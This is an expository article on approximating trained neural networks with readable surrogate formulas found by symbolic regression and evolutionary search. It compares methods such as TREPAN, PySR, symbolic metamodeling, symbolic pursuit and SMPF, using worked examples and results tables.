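# Explaining neural networks with formulas found by evolutionary search

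## Neural networks as functions, and formulas evolved to imitate them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes in numbers that describe a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns one or more numbers, such as a probability of heart disease. Training adjusts the constants, most of which are called *weights*, until the outputs are close to the known answers for a set of examples. The trained network is often accurate, but a person who examines it to see how it works finds only a long list of numbers.

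Symbolic regression is one way around this. It fits data by searching for both the form of a mathematical expression and its constants, so the user doesn't have to choose a form beforehand, such as a straight line, a polynomial or an expression containing a sine. The data usually come from measurements, but they can also come from a trained network. In that case, the user chooses some inputs, records the network's output for each, and searches for an expression that returns nearly the same outputs. Such an expression is called a *surrogate formula* (some papers say metamodel). The search is usually evolutionary: a program keeps a population of candidate formulas, generates new ones from the better ones with random changes, and repeats.

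### Why nobody can read the weights

Strictly speaking, a network is a formula already. In 1995 Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, wrote the output of one unit, the small calculating element that a network repeats many times over, as

$$x_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{ik}x_k + \theta_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The $x_k$ are the outputs of the units that feed unit $i$, the $w_{ik}$ are weights, $\theta_i$ is a constant offset, and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Newer networks often put another function in the place of $\sigma$, but the pattern of a weighted sum followed by a bend remains. A network with one input, two units in the middle (*hidden* units) and one output is then

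$$f(x) = \sigma\big(v_1\,\sigma(w_1x+\theta_1) + v_2\,\sigma(w_2x+\theta_2) + \theta_3\big)$$

That makes seven constants, few enough that a patient reader could sketch the graph. This soon becomes impractical as networks grow. In *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022) used networks that are tiny by present standards, but one of them, for a breast cancer data set of 699 cases, has two hidden layers of 100 units each, with 10,000 weights between those layers alone.

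Apart from length, a network is hard to interpret because its internal representation is usually *distributed*, so what it has learned about its inputs is spread across many hidden units, and no single unit stands for a clear logical entity. Several early methods turned each unit into a rule and read the incoming weights as the rule's preconditions. Thrun pointed out that this works when connections are few and units are either on or off, but ordinary training guarantees neither. A weight's position doesn't give it a fixed meaning either, because swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing the function. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, that being able to examine the weights does not necessarily make a network more interpretable.

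Thrun tried to describe a network exactly with if-then rules, which are easier to read. His network had five hidden units and modelled a robot arm, and the rules were meant to separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit its table. Each rule covers a box in the input space, for instance all positions with the second joint angle below 90.5° and the third below 27.3°. To check a rule, his method assumes that some input in the box gets the opposite classification, gives every unit a range of possible values, and narrows the ranges by linear programming. If the ranges contradict one another, the rule is proved for every input in the box, including untested ones. The method needed many rules. The first ten covered 30.2% of the input space, the first thousand 61.6%, and ten thousand only 84.4%, because the border between safe and unsafe positions is curved and flat-sided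 boxes never quite fill the space beside it. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks.

Some of that bulk, though, comes from describing the network with boxes. By ordinary geometry, the height of such an arm's tip is a short sum of sines of its joint angles, which takes one line of algebra to write but can't be expressed exactly with boxes. Symbolic regression is based on the hope that networks are often like this, and that a richer language will make the description short again. But it fits the formula to a sample of inputs, so it gives up the proof.

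### Measuring an imitation

A *global explanation* is meant to hold over a network's whole input domain, and a *local explanation* only near one chosen input. For example, the line $3x - 1$ describes the curve $x^2 + x$ well near $x = 1$. At $x = 1.1$ the line gives 2.3 and the curve 2.31, but at $x = 3$ they give 8 and 12. Luo and colleagues count a function as a global explanation if it explains a layer "on the whole dataset". This is a weaker requirement than holding over the whole input domain, because a dataset is a finite sample of the inputs a network could meet. Much of the dispute about global formulas concerns this difference.

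*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's. It is distinct from accuracy, which compares outputs with the true labels. If a network returns 6.1 where the correct value is 5, a surrogate that returns 6 has high fidelity because it reproduces the network's error, as it should if the aim is to explain the network.

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy and fidelity separately in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, imitates a network with a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a class. They defined accuracy as the percentage of test examples that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the tree and the network give the same class.

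| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree's fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The promoter row shows why accuracy and agreement with the network have to be measured separately. The tree was only three points less accurate than the network, yet the two gave different classes on about one example in seven. Some of the tree's correct answers were on examples the network got wrong. Although the tree classified well, its agreement with the network was the lowest of the four.

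When the output is a number and not a class, the usual measure is the *mean squared error* (MSE). Write $f$ for the network, $g$ for the surrogate and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the inputs tested:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2$$

Squaring makes large misses expensive: one miss of 3 costs as much as nine misses of 1. The MSE also depends on units, so that an error of 4 may be tiny for a network that predicts house prices and hopeless for one that predicts probabilities. The measure $R^2$ removes the units by dividing by the spread of the network's own outputs around their mean $\bar f$:

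$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

$R^2$ computed against the network's outputs measures how closely a formula imitates the network. A perfect imitation scores 1, a formula that always returns the mean output scores 0, and a formula that does worse than the mean scores below 0. Papers also report $R^2$ against the true labels, where it measures accuracy, so readers have to check which target was used.

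Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, notes that minimising the mean squared error amounts to assuming normally distributed noise with the same variance at every data point. That is reasonable for some measurements, but a network in ordinary use has no such noise. It gives the same output every time for the same input, so any remaining error comes from the formula.

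### Formulas as trees, and how they evolve

To breed formulas, a program needs them in a shape that it can cut and rejoin. An *expression tree* puts operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The formula $x + x \cdot x$ looks like this:

```
      +
     / \
    x   ·
       / \
      x   x
```

It has five nodes, and a formula's complexity is usually measured by counting its nodes. Cranmer makes this the default in PySR, his open-source package for symbolic regression, but lets users set their own complexity values because simplicity depends on the reader. A function that a particle physicist sees every day may look bizarre to someone who studies fluids.

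*Genetic programming* is a search method that improves a population of such trees through selection, mutation and crossover. PySR is a current example, and the settings below are its defaults as given in Cranmer (2023). It starts with 40 separate populations, each containing 1,000 random three-node expressions. To select a parent, it draws 12 expressions at random from one population and takes the fittest with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it discards that expression and applies the same rule to the rest, so weaker formulas are sometimes selected.

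Mutation makes a random change to a copy of the winner. It may rescale a constant, swap one operation for another, insert a node, replace a branch with a single variable or constant, or discard the tree and start again. Crossover swaps a branch of one winner with a branch of another. It accounts for only about one step in a hundred in PySR, although textbooks present it as a main operation.

PySR sometimes keeps a mutation that makes a formula worse. Leaving aside an adjustment for complexity, it keeps a mutation that raises the error by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/(\alpha T)}$, where $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the "temperature" $T$ falls from 1 to 0 during a round. A mutation that adds 0.1 to the error therefore has a 37% chance of being kept at the start of the round and practically none by the end. The new formula replaces the oldest formula in the population rather than the worst.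 Cranmer adopted this rule because earlier work had found that it stops a population from settling too soon on one form. For the same purpose, PySR penalizes formulas whose node count has recently become common, so that both short and long formulas stay in the population.

A round consists of 300,000 such steps. After these steps, PySR *simplifies* the trees by rules of algebra and tunes their constants with a gradient-based method. It delays simplifying because a redundant expression can be one mutation away from a useful one. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ equals zero, but a mutation could turn it into $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$, which may be the form needed to fit the data. After each round, in a step called *migration*, PySR replaces about 5% of each population with formulas from an overall list of the best, and about another 5% with the best formulas of the other populations. The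 populations thus evolve separately most of the time but still exchange good formulas.

In a small example, a network returns 0.1, 1.9 and 6.1 at $x$ = 0, 1 and 2, and selection has picked $x \cdot x$ and $x + 1$ as parents. The first parent gives 0, 1 and 4, so its errors are 0.1, 0.9 and 2.1. Their squares are 0.01, 0.81 and 4.41, with a mean of 1.74. Crossover then replaces the tip "1" in the second parent with the whole of $x \cdot x$, producing $x + x \cdot x$.

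| Formula | Nodes | Values at 0, 1, 2 | MSE | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \cdot x$ (parent) | 3 | 0, 1, 4 | 1.74 | 0.72 |
| $x + 1$ (parent) | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3.48 | 0.45 |
| $x + x \cdot x$ (child) | 5 | 0, 2, 6 | 0.01 | 0.998 |

Neither parent formula was close to the target, but each contained part of it. The exchange also produces the constant 1, which has an error of 9.21 and would soon be eliminated. There is nothing to simplify, since $x(x+1)$ also has five nodes. Real searches take much longer. The teaching page *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, which also reaches its answer after one generation from a population of four, describes its example as contrived and the quick success as atypical.

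PySR returns a list called the *Pareto front*, which contains the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. In the small case, with only addition and multiplication allowed, the front might begin with $x$ (one node, error 5.88). If a mutation turns $x \cdot x$ into a constant times $x$, tuning the constant gives $2.82x$. This formula also has three nodes, but its error is only 0.36, so it would replace $x \cdot x$ on the list. Next comes $x + x \cdot x$, with five nodes and an error of 0.01. The user can see how much the error falls as the formulas get more complex, and either chooses one or leaves the choice to a rule built into the software.

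### Where the method came from

Automated search for formulas is older than its evolutionary form. Cranmer recounts that in the 1970s and 1980s, a program named BACON used rules of thumb to search through expression trees and recovered simple laws of physics from idealised data. Separately, a few researchers were learning to evolve programs. In 1981, Richard Forsyth evolved small trees that classified crime-scene evidence for the British Home Office, and John Koza developed the idea into a general method with a patent in 1988 and a book in 1992. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, by Koza and Poli, describes genetic programming as a technique for discovering computer programs automatically on Darwinian principles. A formula is about the simplest program there is, since it only takes in numbers and returns a number, and *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection*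 (Koza, 1994) already lists symbolic regression among its keywords.

Imitating a network with a simpler model came from the rule extraction work of the 1990s. Thrun looked inside the network to prove his rules, while Craven and Shavlik had the network label any input they chose to generate. Their method, TREPAN, considered at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, before it chose each test in its decision tree, whereas a tree learned from data alone runs short of examples towards its lower branches. On the heart data, TREPAN's tree reached 81.8% accuracy, against 71.0% for a standard tree learned directly from the data. Later researchers used genetic programming to search for the description. Rabuñal, Dorado and colleagues (2004) published a paper on extracting rules from networks in this way. In *What's inside the black-box?*, Evans, Xue and Zhang (2019) evolved global explanations of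 black-box models, optimising for both accuracy and simplicity, and reported that a single tree could approximate a 200-layer network or an ensemble of 500 decision trees. They also reported that their trees were far simpler than those of existing methods and reproduced the models about as well. Zhou and colleagues describe this line of work as the evolution of decision trees, so it used evolutionary search to explain models but did not yet produce algebraic formulas.

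### The views in dispute

Some later researchers, like Evans and colleagues, look for one formula to represent the whole network. Luo and colleagues instead give each layer its own formula, so that the formulas follow the intermediate steps of the calculation as well as matching its output. Others doubt that a formula short enough to read can cover a complex network. Silva (2020), in *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models*, evolves a formula for the neighbourhood of a single input. A related group would build the model as a readable formula from the start instead of imitating a network.

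The disagreement is partly about search, since a short and faithful formula is no use if evolution cannot find it. It is also about untested inputs, both between and beyond the tested ones, where the formula and the network may differ without anyone noticing. Even a formula that matched the network on every input might compute the outputs by different steps. How much these problems matter depends on the formula's use. An approximation can be enough for a scientist looking for ideas, but an auditor needs to know whether the formula leaves out behaviour relevant to the decision and, if it does, what can still be safely concluded from it.

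## The case for one formula for the whole network

The main argument for a single formula is that it can answer several kinds of question, while many explanation methods answer only one. LIME, for example, fits a straight line to a model's outputs near one input and reports the slopes. The slopes rank the features (the input variables) for that case, but they don't show whether the model's response is curved or whether two features reinforce each other. In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019) proposed replacing the model with an equation and using calculus to derive every other explanation from it. They called the equation a symbolic metamodel and intended it to be "a full mathematical description of the original model".

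### What the formula would provide

Their illustration is a network that predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease from age, $x_1$, and blood pressure, $x_2$, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The surrogate formula is

$$g(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2\,(1 - x_2e^{-x_1})$$

For a person with both values at 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 0.17. Its derivative at that point is 0.42 with respect to age and 0.20 with respect to blood pressure, so a small rise in (rescaled) age increases the predicted risk about twice as fast as an equal rise in blood pressure. Differentiating once by each variable gives 0.70, which is positive, so age matters more when blood pressure is higher. The same algebra works for any other person without a new fit. These numbers are the coefficients of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a polynomial. Alaa and van der Schaar describe LIME as the special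 case that stops at the straight-line terms.

A formula can also express the overall shape of the response, which local slopes can't. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zame and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with an exponential model from survival statistics. With one feature, the model might be $e^{2x}$. The line fitted at $x=0$ is $1+2x$, which gives 3 at $x=1$, where the model gives 7.39. Adding a squared term raises the 3 to 5, and further terms help, but no polynomial matches the exponential exactly. If the explanation can use exponentials, one term is enough for the whole range.

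All of this requires only querying the model, so the user doesn't need to know its weights or even its type. Alaa and van der Schaar applied their method to XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, which they trained on data from 2,000 breast cancer patients in the UK cancer registry to predict death within five years. Clinical guidelines ask for such models to be transparent equations, and doctors already use one called PREDICT. XGBoost was better at ranking patients by risk, scoring 0.833 against 0.762 for PREDICT, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alaa and van der Schaar then fitted a surrogate to each model, compared the importance of the features, and concluded that PREDICT overrates some features and underrates others.

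The 0.833, however, is XGBoost's score. A doctor who used the equation instead would also need to know how accurate the equation is and how closely its predictions match XGBoost's. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (2019), the reviewers valued the work, but their discussion centred on its limited evaluation and on the grounds for calling the resulting models interpretable.

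### Kolmogorov's theorem

To search for a formula of many variables, a program needs some general pattern to fill in. Three methods take theirs from a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1957, the *Kolmogorov superposition theorem*. It applies to any continuous function $f$ of $d$ variables, each between 0 and 1, and guarantees that continuous one-variable functions exist for which

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \sum_{i=1}^{2d+1} g_i^{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}^{\text{in}}(x_j)\Big)$$

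Each inner function transforms one variable. Each outer function transforms a sum of the inner results, and the formula then adds the outer results. Addition is therefore the only step that combines variables. Products of positive numbers also fit this form, since $x_1x_2 = e^{\log x_1 + \log x_2}$ uses two inner logarithms and one outer exponential.

The theorem turns a search over formulas of many variables into a search over functions of one variable, which is much easier to organise. It doesn't guarantee that these functions are simple, and they can be so irregular that nobody could write them down. Alaa and van der Schaar themselves cite a 1989 paper by Girosi and Poggio with the subtitle "Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant". The full pattern is also large. Two features need 5 outer and 10 inner functions, and ten features need 21 and 210. All three methods therefore keep only part of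 the pattern, and they differ mostly in which part they keep.

Symbolic metamodeling, the method of Alaa and van der Schaar, keeps a single outer function and makes it do nothing, so that only a sum of bent features remains. In such a sum no feature can affect another, so the authors add the product of every pair of features as an extra input:

$$g(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}(x_ix_j)$$

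For ten features this has 55 terms, which Crabbe and colleagues consider too many to interpret. The method also can't represent some functions, such as $x_1x_2x_3$, as Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023) point out in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*. Every term in the sum contains at most two features, so differentiating the sum by $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in turn gives zero, whereas differentiating $x_1x_2x_3$ the same way gives 1.

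### Meijer G-functions

The pattern doesn't specify which curves to use. Ordinary symbolic regression picks them from a fixed list, such as sine, logarithm and square. Gradient descent can't choose from such a list. It computes how the error changes with each adjustable number and moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the error, but there are no intermediate steps between sine and logarithm. Alaa and van der Schaar therefore wanted a single adjustable curve that could turn into any of these, so that gradient descent could find the right one.

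They found such a curve in the *Meijer G-function*, which C. S. Meijer introduced in the 1930s and 1940s:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi i}\int_L \frac{A(s)}{B(s)}\,x^s\,ds$$

$L$ is a path through the complex numbers, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The numerator, $A(s)$, is the product of $m$ factors $\Gamma(b_j-s)$ and $n$ factors $\Gamma(1-a_j+s)$. The denominator, $B(s)$, is the product, over the remaining parameters, of $q-m$ factors $\Gamma(1-b_j+s)$ and $p-n$ factors $\Gamma(a_j-s)$. (This is Crabbe and colleagues' definition. The papers on the other two methods have a plus sign in the last factor.) The whole numbers $m,n,p,q$ fix the number of gamma factors, and gradient descent tunes the real numbers $a_j$ and $b_j$. With one factor, $\Gamma(b-s)$, the integral is $x^be^{-x}$, which gives $e^{-x}$ when $b=0$ and $xe^{-x}$ when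 $b=1$. With more factors, other settings give $\log(1+x)$, cosine, arctangent and most other textbook functions.

But these familiar functions require special parameter values. The logarithm, for example, needs $a=(1,1)$ and $b=(1,0)$. If all four values move slightly off the whole numbers, the result is in general a hypergeometric function, an infinite series with no simpler form. A G-function usually simplifies because gamma factors cancel or combine, which depends on parameters being equal or differing by whole numbers. Gradient descent stops where the error is low, which need not be at such values. When Abroshan and colleagues fitted $e^{-3x_1+x_2}$ with symbolic pursuit, the method of Crabbe and colleagues, the parameters were 0.24, −0.06, 0.16, −0.47 and 0.43, and they could not find a closed form for the curve.

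With one variable and few parameters, a formula that is slightly off can still be readable. For $e^{-3x}$, Alaa and van der Schaar obtained $x^{0.000004}e^{-2.99x}$, which is easy to read because the first factor is practically 1. When the result is not readable, their program tries random parameter settings close to the tuned ones to look for a familiar function. If that fails, it replaces the curve with a polynomial. The polynomial may be accurate, but it doesn't show the user whether the model's response was exponential, which was one of the reasons for wanting a formula.

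Crabbe and colleagues met the same problem with a network that predicts wine quality. They chose a surrogate with two terms, neither of which seemed to have a familiar expression, so they expanded it around one wine and read off the coefficients. Alcohol, sulphates and pH mattered most. LIME also ranked these highly, along with two sulphur dioxide measurements that the surrogate did not. The quadratic terms indicated that the effect of fixed acidity depends on density, sulphates and alcohol, which LIME's linear model can't express. This is useful, but it describes the surrogate only near one wine. A global formula that can be read only by expanding it locally shows which features matter and interact, but not the function's overall shape. Crabbe and colleagues acknowledge that some practitioners won't find such functions interpretable, and suggest a penalty that pushes gamma factors to cancel.

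### Symbolic pursuit, and whether it can multiply

Symbolic pursuit keeps the outer functions and makes the inner ones linear, so each term is a G-function of a weighted sum of the features. The method adapts *projection pursuit*, an older statistical technique. It finds the weights and the curve that best fit the network's output, subtracts that term, and repeats the process on the remainder until little is left. After adding each term, it readjusts the earlier ones. For every curve, it tries five settings of $m,n,p,q$, chosen to cover most familiar functions.

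The formulas it produced were short. Crabbe and colleagues trained networks on five public data sets, with five random splits of each, and compared the surrogates with the networks on held-out data:

| Data set | Network's $R^2$ against true labels | Surrogate's $R^2$ against the network | Terms in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.179 | 0.964 | 1–2 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.426 | 0.978 | 1–2 |
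| Boston housing | 0.681 | 0.952 | 1–3 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.926 | 0.988 | 1–2 |
| Concrete strength | 0.538 | 0.988 | 1–3 |

Matching a whole network with one to three terms is a strong result for the single-formula view, but the left-hand column shows that three of the networks predicted their targets poorly. Their training used a software library's default settings. A network that has learned little may well compute a smooth, simple function that is easier to imitate than a well-trained network's. The energy network is the best evidence because it was accurate and the surrogates still matched it with at most two terms.

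Abroshan and colleagues object that symbolic pursuit can't represent even the product $x_1x_2$, and they present this as a major problem with the method. School algebra suggests otherwise:

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2}{4}$$

Both squares are curves applied to linear combinations of the features, as the method requires. There is a complication, because a G-function needs an argument between 0 and 1. Symbolic pursuit therefore divides each weighted sum by the length of its weight vector times $\sqrt d$, and replaces negative results with zero. With two features, the sum $x_1+x_2$ becomes $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which causes no difficulty. But $x_1-x_2$ becomes $(x_1-x_2)/2$ where $x_1$ is larger and zero everywhere else, so half of the second square is lost. A third term with the signs reversed restores it. Writing $[z]^+$ for $z$ when positive and 0 otherwise,

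$$x_1x_2 = \Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\Big)^2 - \Big(\Big[\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}\Big]^+\Big)^2 - \Big(\Big[\frac{x_2-x_1}{2}\Big]^+\Big)^2$$

At $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=0.2$ the three terms are 0.25, 0.09 and 0, and $0.25-0.09$ is 0.16, the correct product. Crabbe and colleagues prove that their five settings include the square, so the method can produce this formula and the claim is wrong as stated. A weaker complaint still holds, because a reader who sees three squares may not recognise a product, and a method that adds one term at a time may produce some other combination that fits nearly as well.

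### From tuning constants to tuning building blocks

G-functions allow gradient descent but are hard to read, while the fixed list of functions in ordinary symbolic regression is easier to read but doesn't allow gradient descent. Abroshan and colleagues' method, *symbolic metamodeling using primitive functions* (SMPF), is a compromise between the two that depends on an older idea about constants.

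Genetic programming is better at finding the form of an expression than its constants. Evett and Fernandez described this weakness in *Numeric Mutation Improves the Discovery of Numeric Constants in Genetic Programming* and reduced it by randomly mutating the constants. Topchy and Punch (2001), in *Faster Genetic Programming based on Local Gradient Search of Numeric Leaf Values*, applied gradient search to the constants at the leaves of the expression tree. Unlike random mutation, gradient search takes into account which direction of change would help.

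The small example from the previous section, with outputs of 0.1, 1.9 and 6.1 at $x$ = 0, 1 and 2, can show how much gradient descent helps. Suppose evolution has produced $c\cdot x$ with $c=1$. The derivative of the mean squared error with respect to $c$ is $\tfrac{10}{3}(c-2.82)$, or about −6.07, so increasing $c$ lowers the error. A step of 0.1 times the derivative moves $c$ to 1.61. Each further step removes a third of the remaining distance to 2.82, and after twenty steps $c$ is within 0.001 of the best value. Random mutation could need many generations to get that close, and selection might meanwhile discard a formula with a good form because its constant was bad.

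Computer scientists call this kind of search a *memetic algorithm*. Dou and Rockett (2018) define it as population-based global search combined with local search, and observed that it was still comparatively rare in genetic programming. Trujillo, Z-Flores and colleagues (2018) made a similar point in *Local Search is Underused in Genetic Programming*. PySR, which tunes the constants in its formulas after each round, fits Dou and Rockett's definition.

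Abroshan and colleagues extended the tuning from constants to building blocks. Their search places $a\sin(bx+c)$ in the formula instead of a bare sine, and gradient descent sets $a$, $b$ and $c$. They believe that theirs is the first method to train building blocks in this way, though earlier work had already combined evolution with gradients, for instance to classify images (Evans, Al-Sahaf and colleagues, 2019). The step from constants to building blocks is fairly small, because an ordinary expression tree can represent $a\cdot\sin(b\cdot x+c)$ with eight nodes and tune its three constants. The practical difference is that evolution no longer has to assemble those eight nodes by chance, since each building block already includes its adjustable constants.

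### How SMPF works

An SMPF formula is a tree with three layers. The features are at the bottom, a few middle nodes are above them, and a single root is at the top. Every connecting line, or *edge*, carries a one-variable function. A middle node adds up what comes in from below, the edge above it bends the sum, and the root adds the results. This is Kolmogorov's pattern with fewer middle nodes and with some of the inner functions missing:

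$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} g_i\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} g_{ij}(x_j)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of middle nodes, smaller than the theorem's $2d+1$, and $N(i)$ is the set of features connected to node $i$. The functions on the edges come from five families of *primitive functions*:

| Family | Form | Numbers to tune |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial | $ax^3+bx^2+cx+d$ | 4 |
| Exponential | $ae^{-bx}$ | 2 |
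| Sine | $a\sin(bx+c)$ | 3 |
| Logarithm | $a\log(bx+c)$ | 3 |
| Fraction | $ax/(bx^2+cx+d)$ | 4 |

The product $x_1x_2$ needs one middle node and three edges, with a logarithm on each lower edge and an exponential on the upper one. Every function family is familiar, so any tree can be written in ordinary notation. This removes the main objection to G-functions. Experts in a particular field can substitute other families.

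A run begins with $M$ random trees, 20 in the published experiments. The program draws the number of middle nodes from a range set by the user, then connects each feature to each middle node with probability $p_0$. If a feature has no connection, the program gives it one. It picks a family for each edge at random and draws the starting numbers from a normal distribution.

Next, the program tunes each tree just enough to compare the trees fairly. It runs $k$ steps of gradient descent on all of a tree's numbers at once, with $k = 20$ in most of the experiments. It computes the derivatives with the chain rule. For a number on a lower edge, it multiplies that edge's derivative by the slope of the upper edge at the current sum.

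The program then scores each tree by

$$\text{fitness} = \text{MSE} + \lambda E$$

where the error is measured against the network's outputs, $E$ is the number of edges, and the user sets $\lambda$. Despite the name, a lower score is better. An extra edge pays for itself only if it reduces the error by more than $\lambda$. Since the penalty counts edges and not constants, a cubic with four numbers costs no more than an exponential with two, and a formula with few edges can still be long on paper.

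Only the best $s$ trees survive. With 20 trees and $s=4$, each survivor stays in the population and produces four children. Crossover replaces one of the survivor's middle nodes, along with all its edges, with a middle node and its edges from another survivor. A middle node and its edges form a complete term of the sum, so crossover exchanges only whole terms. Mutation either changes an edge's family and resets its numbers to random values, or deletes an edge between a feature and a middle node. The new population then goes through gradient descent again, and the cycle repeats until a tree scores below a threshold or the search reaches its limit on rounds.

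Children keep the tuned numbers of every edge they inherit. Abroshan and colleagues call the search *Lamarckian* for this reason, after the biologist Lamarck, who wrongly believed that animals pass on what they acquire during life. Keeping the numbers saves work because a term that took forty gradient steps to tune over two rounds doesn't have to start again in the next tree.

### The results of 2023

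Abroshan and colleagues first tested SMPF on four known functions of two variables, without any network. They compared it with symbolic pursuit, symbolic metamodeling and ordinary symbolic regression, for which they used a software library named gplearn. The figures are $R^2$, averaged over repeated runs, and sinc is the function $\sin(z)/z$:

| Target function | SMPF | Symbolic pursuit | gplearn | Symbolic metamodeling |
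|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-3x_1+x_2}$ | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.658 | 0.273 |
| $\sin(x_1x_2)$ | 0.962 | 0.978 | 0.988 | −2.039 |
| $x_1x_2/(x_1^2+x_2)$ | 0.895 | 0.878 | 0.256 | −5.461 |
| $\text{sinc}(x_1^2+x_2)$ | 0.952 | 0.937 | 0.886 | −0.263 |

SMPF came first on three of the four functions, but on two of those its lead over symbolic pursuit was about as large as the variation between runs. The two methods differed clearly only on the exponential. SMPF correctly identified the outer exponential there, but put a sine and a fraction in the exponent, where the target has plain multiples of the variables.

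The row for $\sin(x_1x_2)$ is the most informative. Plain symbolic regression did best, probably because a product is a single node in an ordinary tree. SMPF had only one middle node in this experiment, and no choice of the five families on three edges reproduces the function exactly. Symbolic pursuit scored 0.978, although it supposedly can't represent $x_1x_2$. Symbolic metamodeling takes $x_1x_2$ as a ready-made input and needs only to apply a one-variable function to it, yet it did worse than a constant. The part of Kolmogorov's pattern that the method dropped can't explain this failure, so the cause must be the optimisation or its settings. Its column is therefore weak evidence of what the method could do if properly tuned.

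This test also hardly needed evolutionary search. Three edges and five families allow only 125 ways to assign families to edges, and a run of 30 rounds with 20 trees can examine several hundred trees. Crossover could only copy another survivor, since each tree had only one middle node to exchange. A simple loop over all 125 assignments, with a few random starts for each, would have been enough. The experiment therefore tests the primitive functions and the gradient tuning, but hardly tests genetic programming.

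The choice of families mattered as well. The SMPF paper repeats the test with two other sets. Without the sine family, $R^2$ on $\sin(x_1x_2)$ fell from 0.962 to 0.840, and without the logarithm and the fraction, $R^2$ on the third function fell from 0.895 to 0.762. The paper concludes that the results don't depend much on the set, but these drops cast some doubt on that. SMPF does well when the user has guessed the right families, which is easier with a test function than with a network.

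The gaps between the methods widened with four to eight variables. On a four-variable exponential, SMPF scored 0.979 and gplearn scored 0.412. Symbolic pursuit scored −0.008 with its default random seed and 0.649 with another, and the paper's comparison uses the higher score. But on fractions of four to eight variables, symbolic pursuit beat SMPF every time, by 0.05 to 0.09.

A second experiment tested whether the formulas could identify the most important features. The authors trained networks with 200 hidden units on three artificial data sets with ten features each, of which only a few affected the answer. They fitted a formula to each network and expanded it around 1,000 inputs to rank the features. SMPF had the best median rank on one data set, with just two relevant features, and was among the best on another. On the third, it did about as well as the other global methods, and only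 SHAP, which divides a single prediction into contributions from the features, did better. One formula per network thus ranked features roughly as well as methods built solely for that purpose. But the rankings were judged against the features used to generate the data, not the features the networks used. If a network had wrongly learned to use an irrelevant feature, a faithful formula would have ranked that feature highly and scored worse as a result.

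The experiment closest to real use involved models trained on public data. One was an ordinary neural network, and the other a support vector machine, a different type of predictor. In addition to the yacht data, the appendix has results for the energy data, where the authors included gplearn. The figures are $R^2$ against the model being explained:

| Model explained | SMPF | Symbolic pursuit | gplearn |
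|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, neural network | 0.993 | 0.978 | not reported |
| Yacht, support vector machine | 0.967 | 0.974 | not reported |
| Energy, neural network | 0.970 | 0.996 | 0.933 |
| Energy, support vector machine | 0.962 | 0.978 | 0.935 |

SMPF imitated the yacht network more closely than symbolic pursuit did, but symbolic pursuit was closer in the other three cases. SMPF's advantages are that its formulas use familiar functions and that it took only 45 minutes on a personal computer for the yacht network, compared with 215 for symbolic pursuit. Symbolic pursuit is slow because its search evaluates G-functions a great many times, and each evaluation takes one to four seconds.

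On the yacht data, SMPF's formulas also predicted the true labels better than the support vector machine did, with an $R^2$ of 0.829 against 0.781. Abroshan and colleagues suggest that the support vector machine had overfitted, learning noise in its training data that the simpler formulas did not capture. This makes the formulas better predictors but less faithful explanations of the support vector machine.

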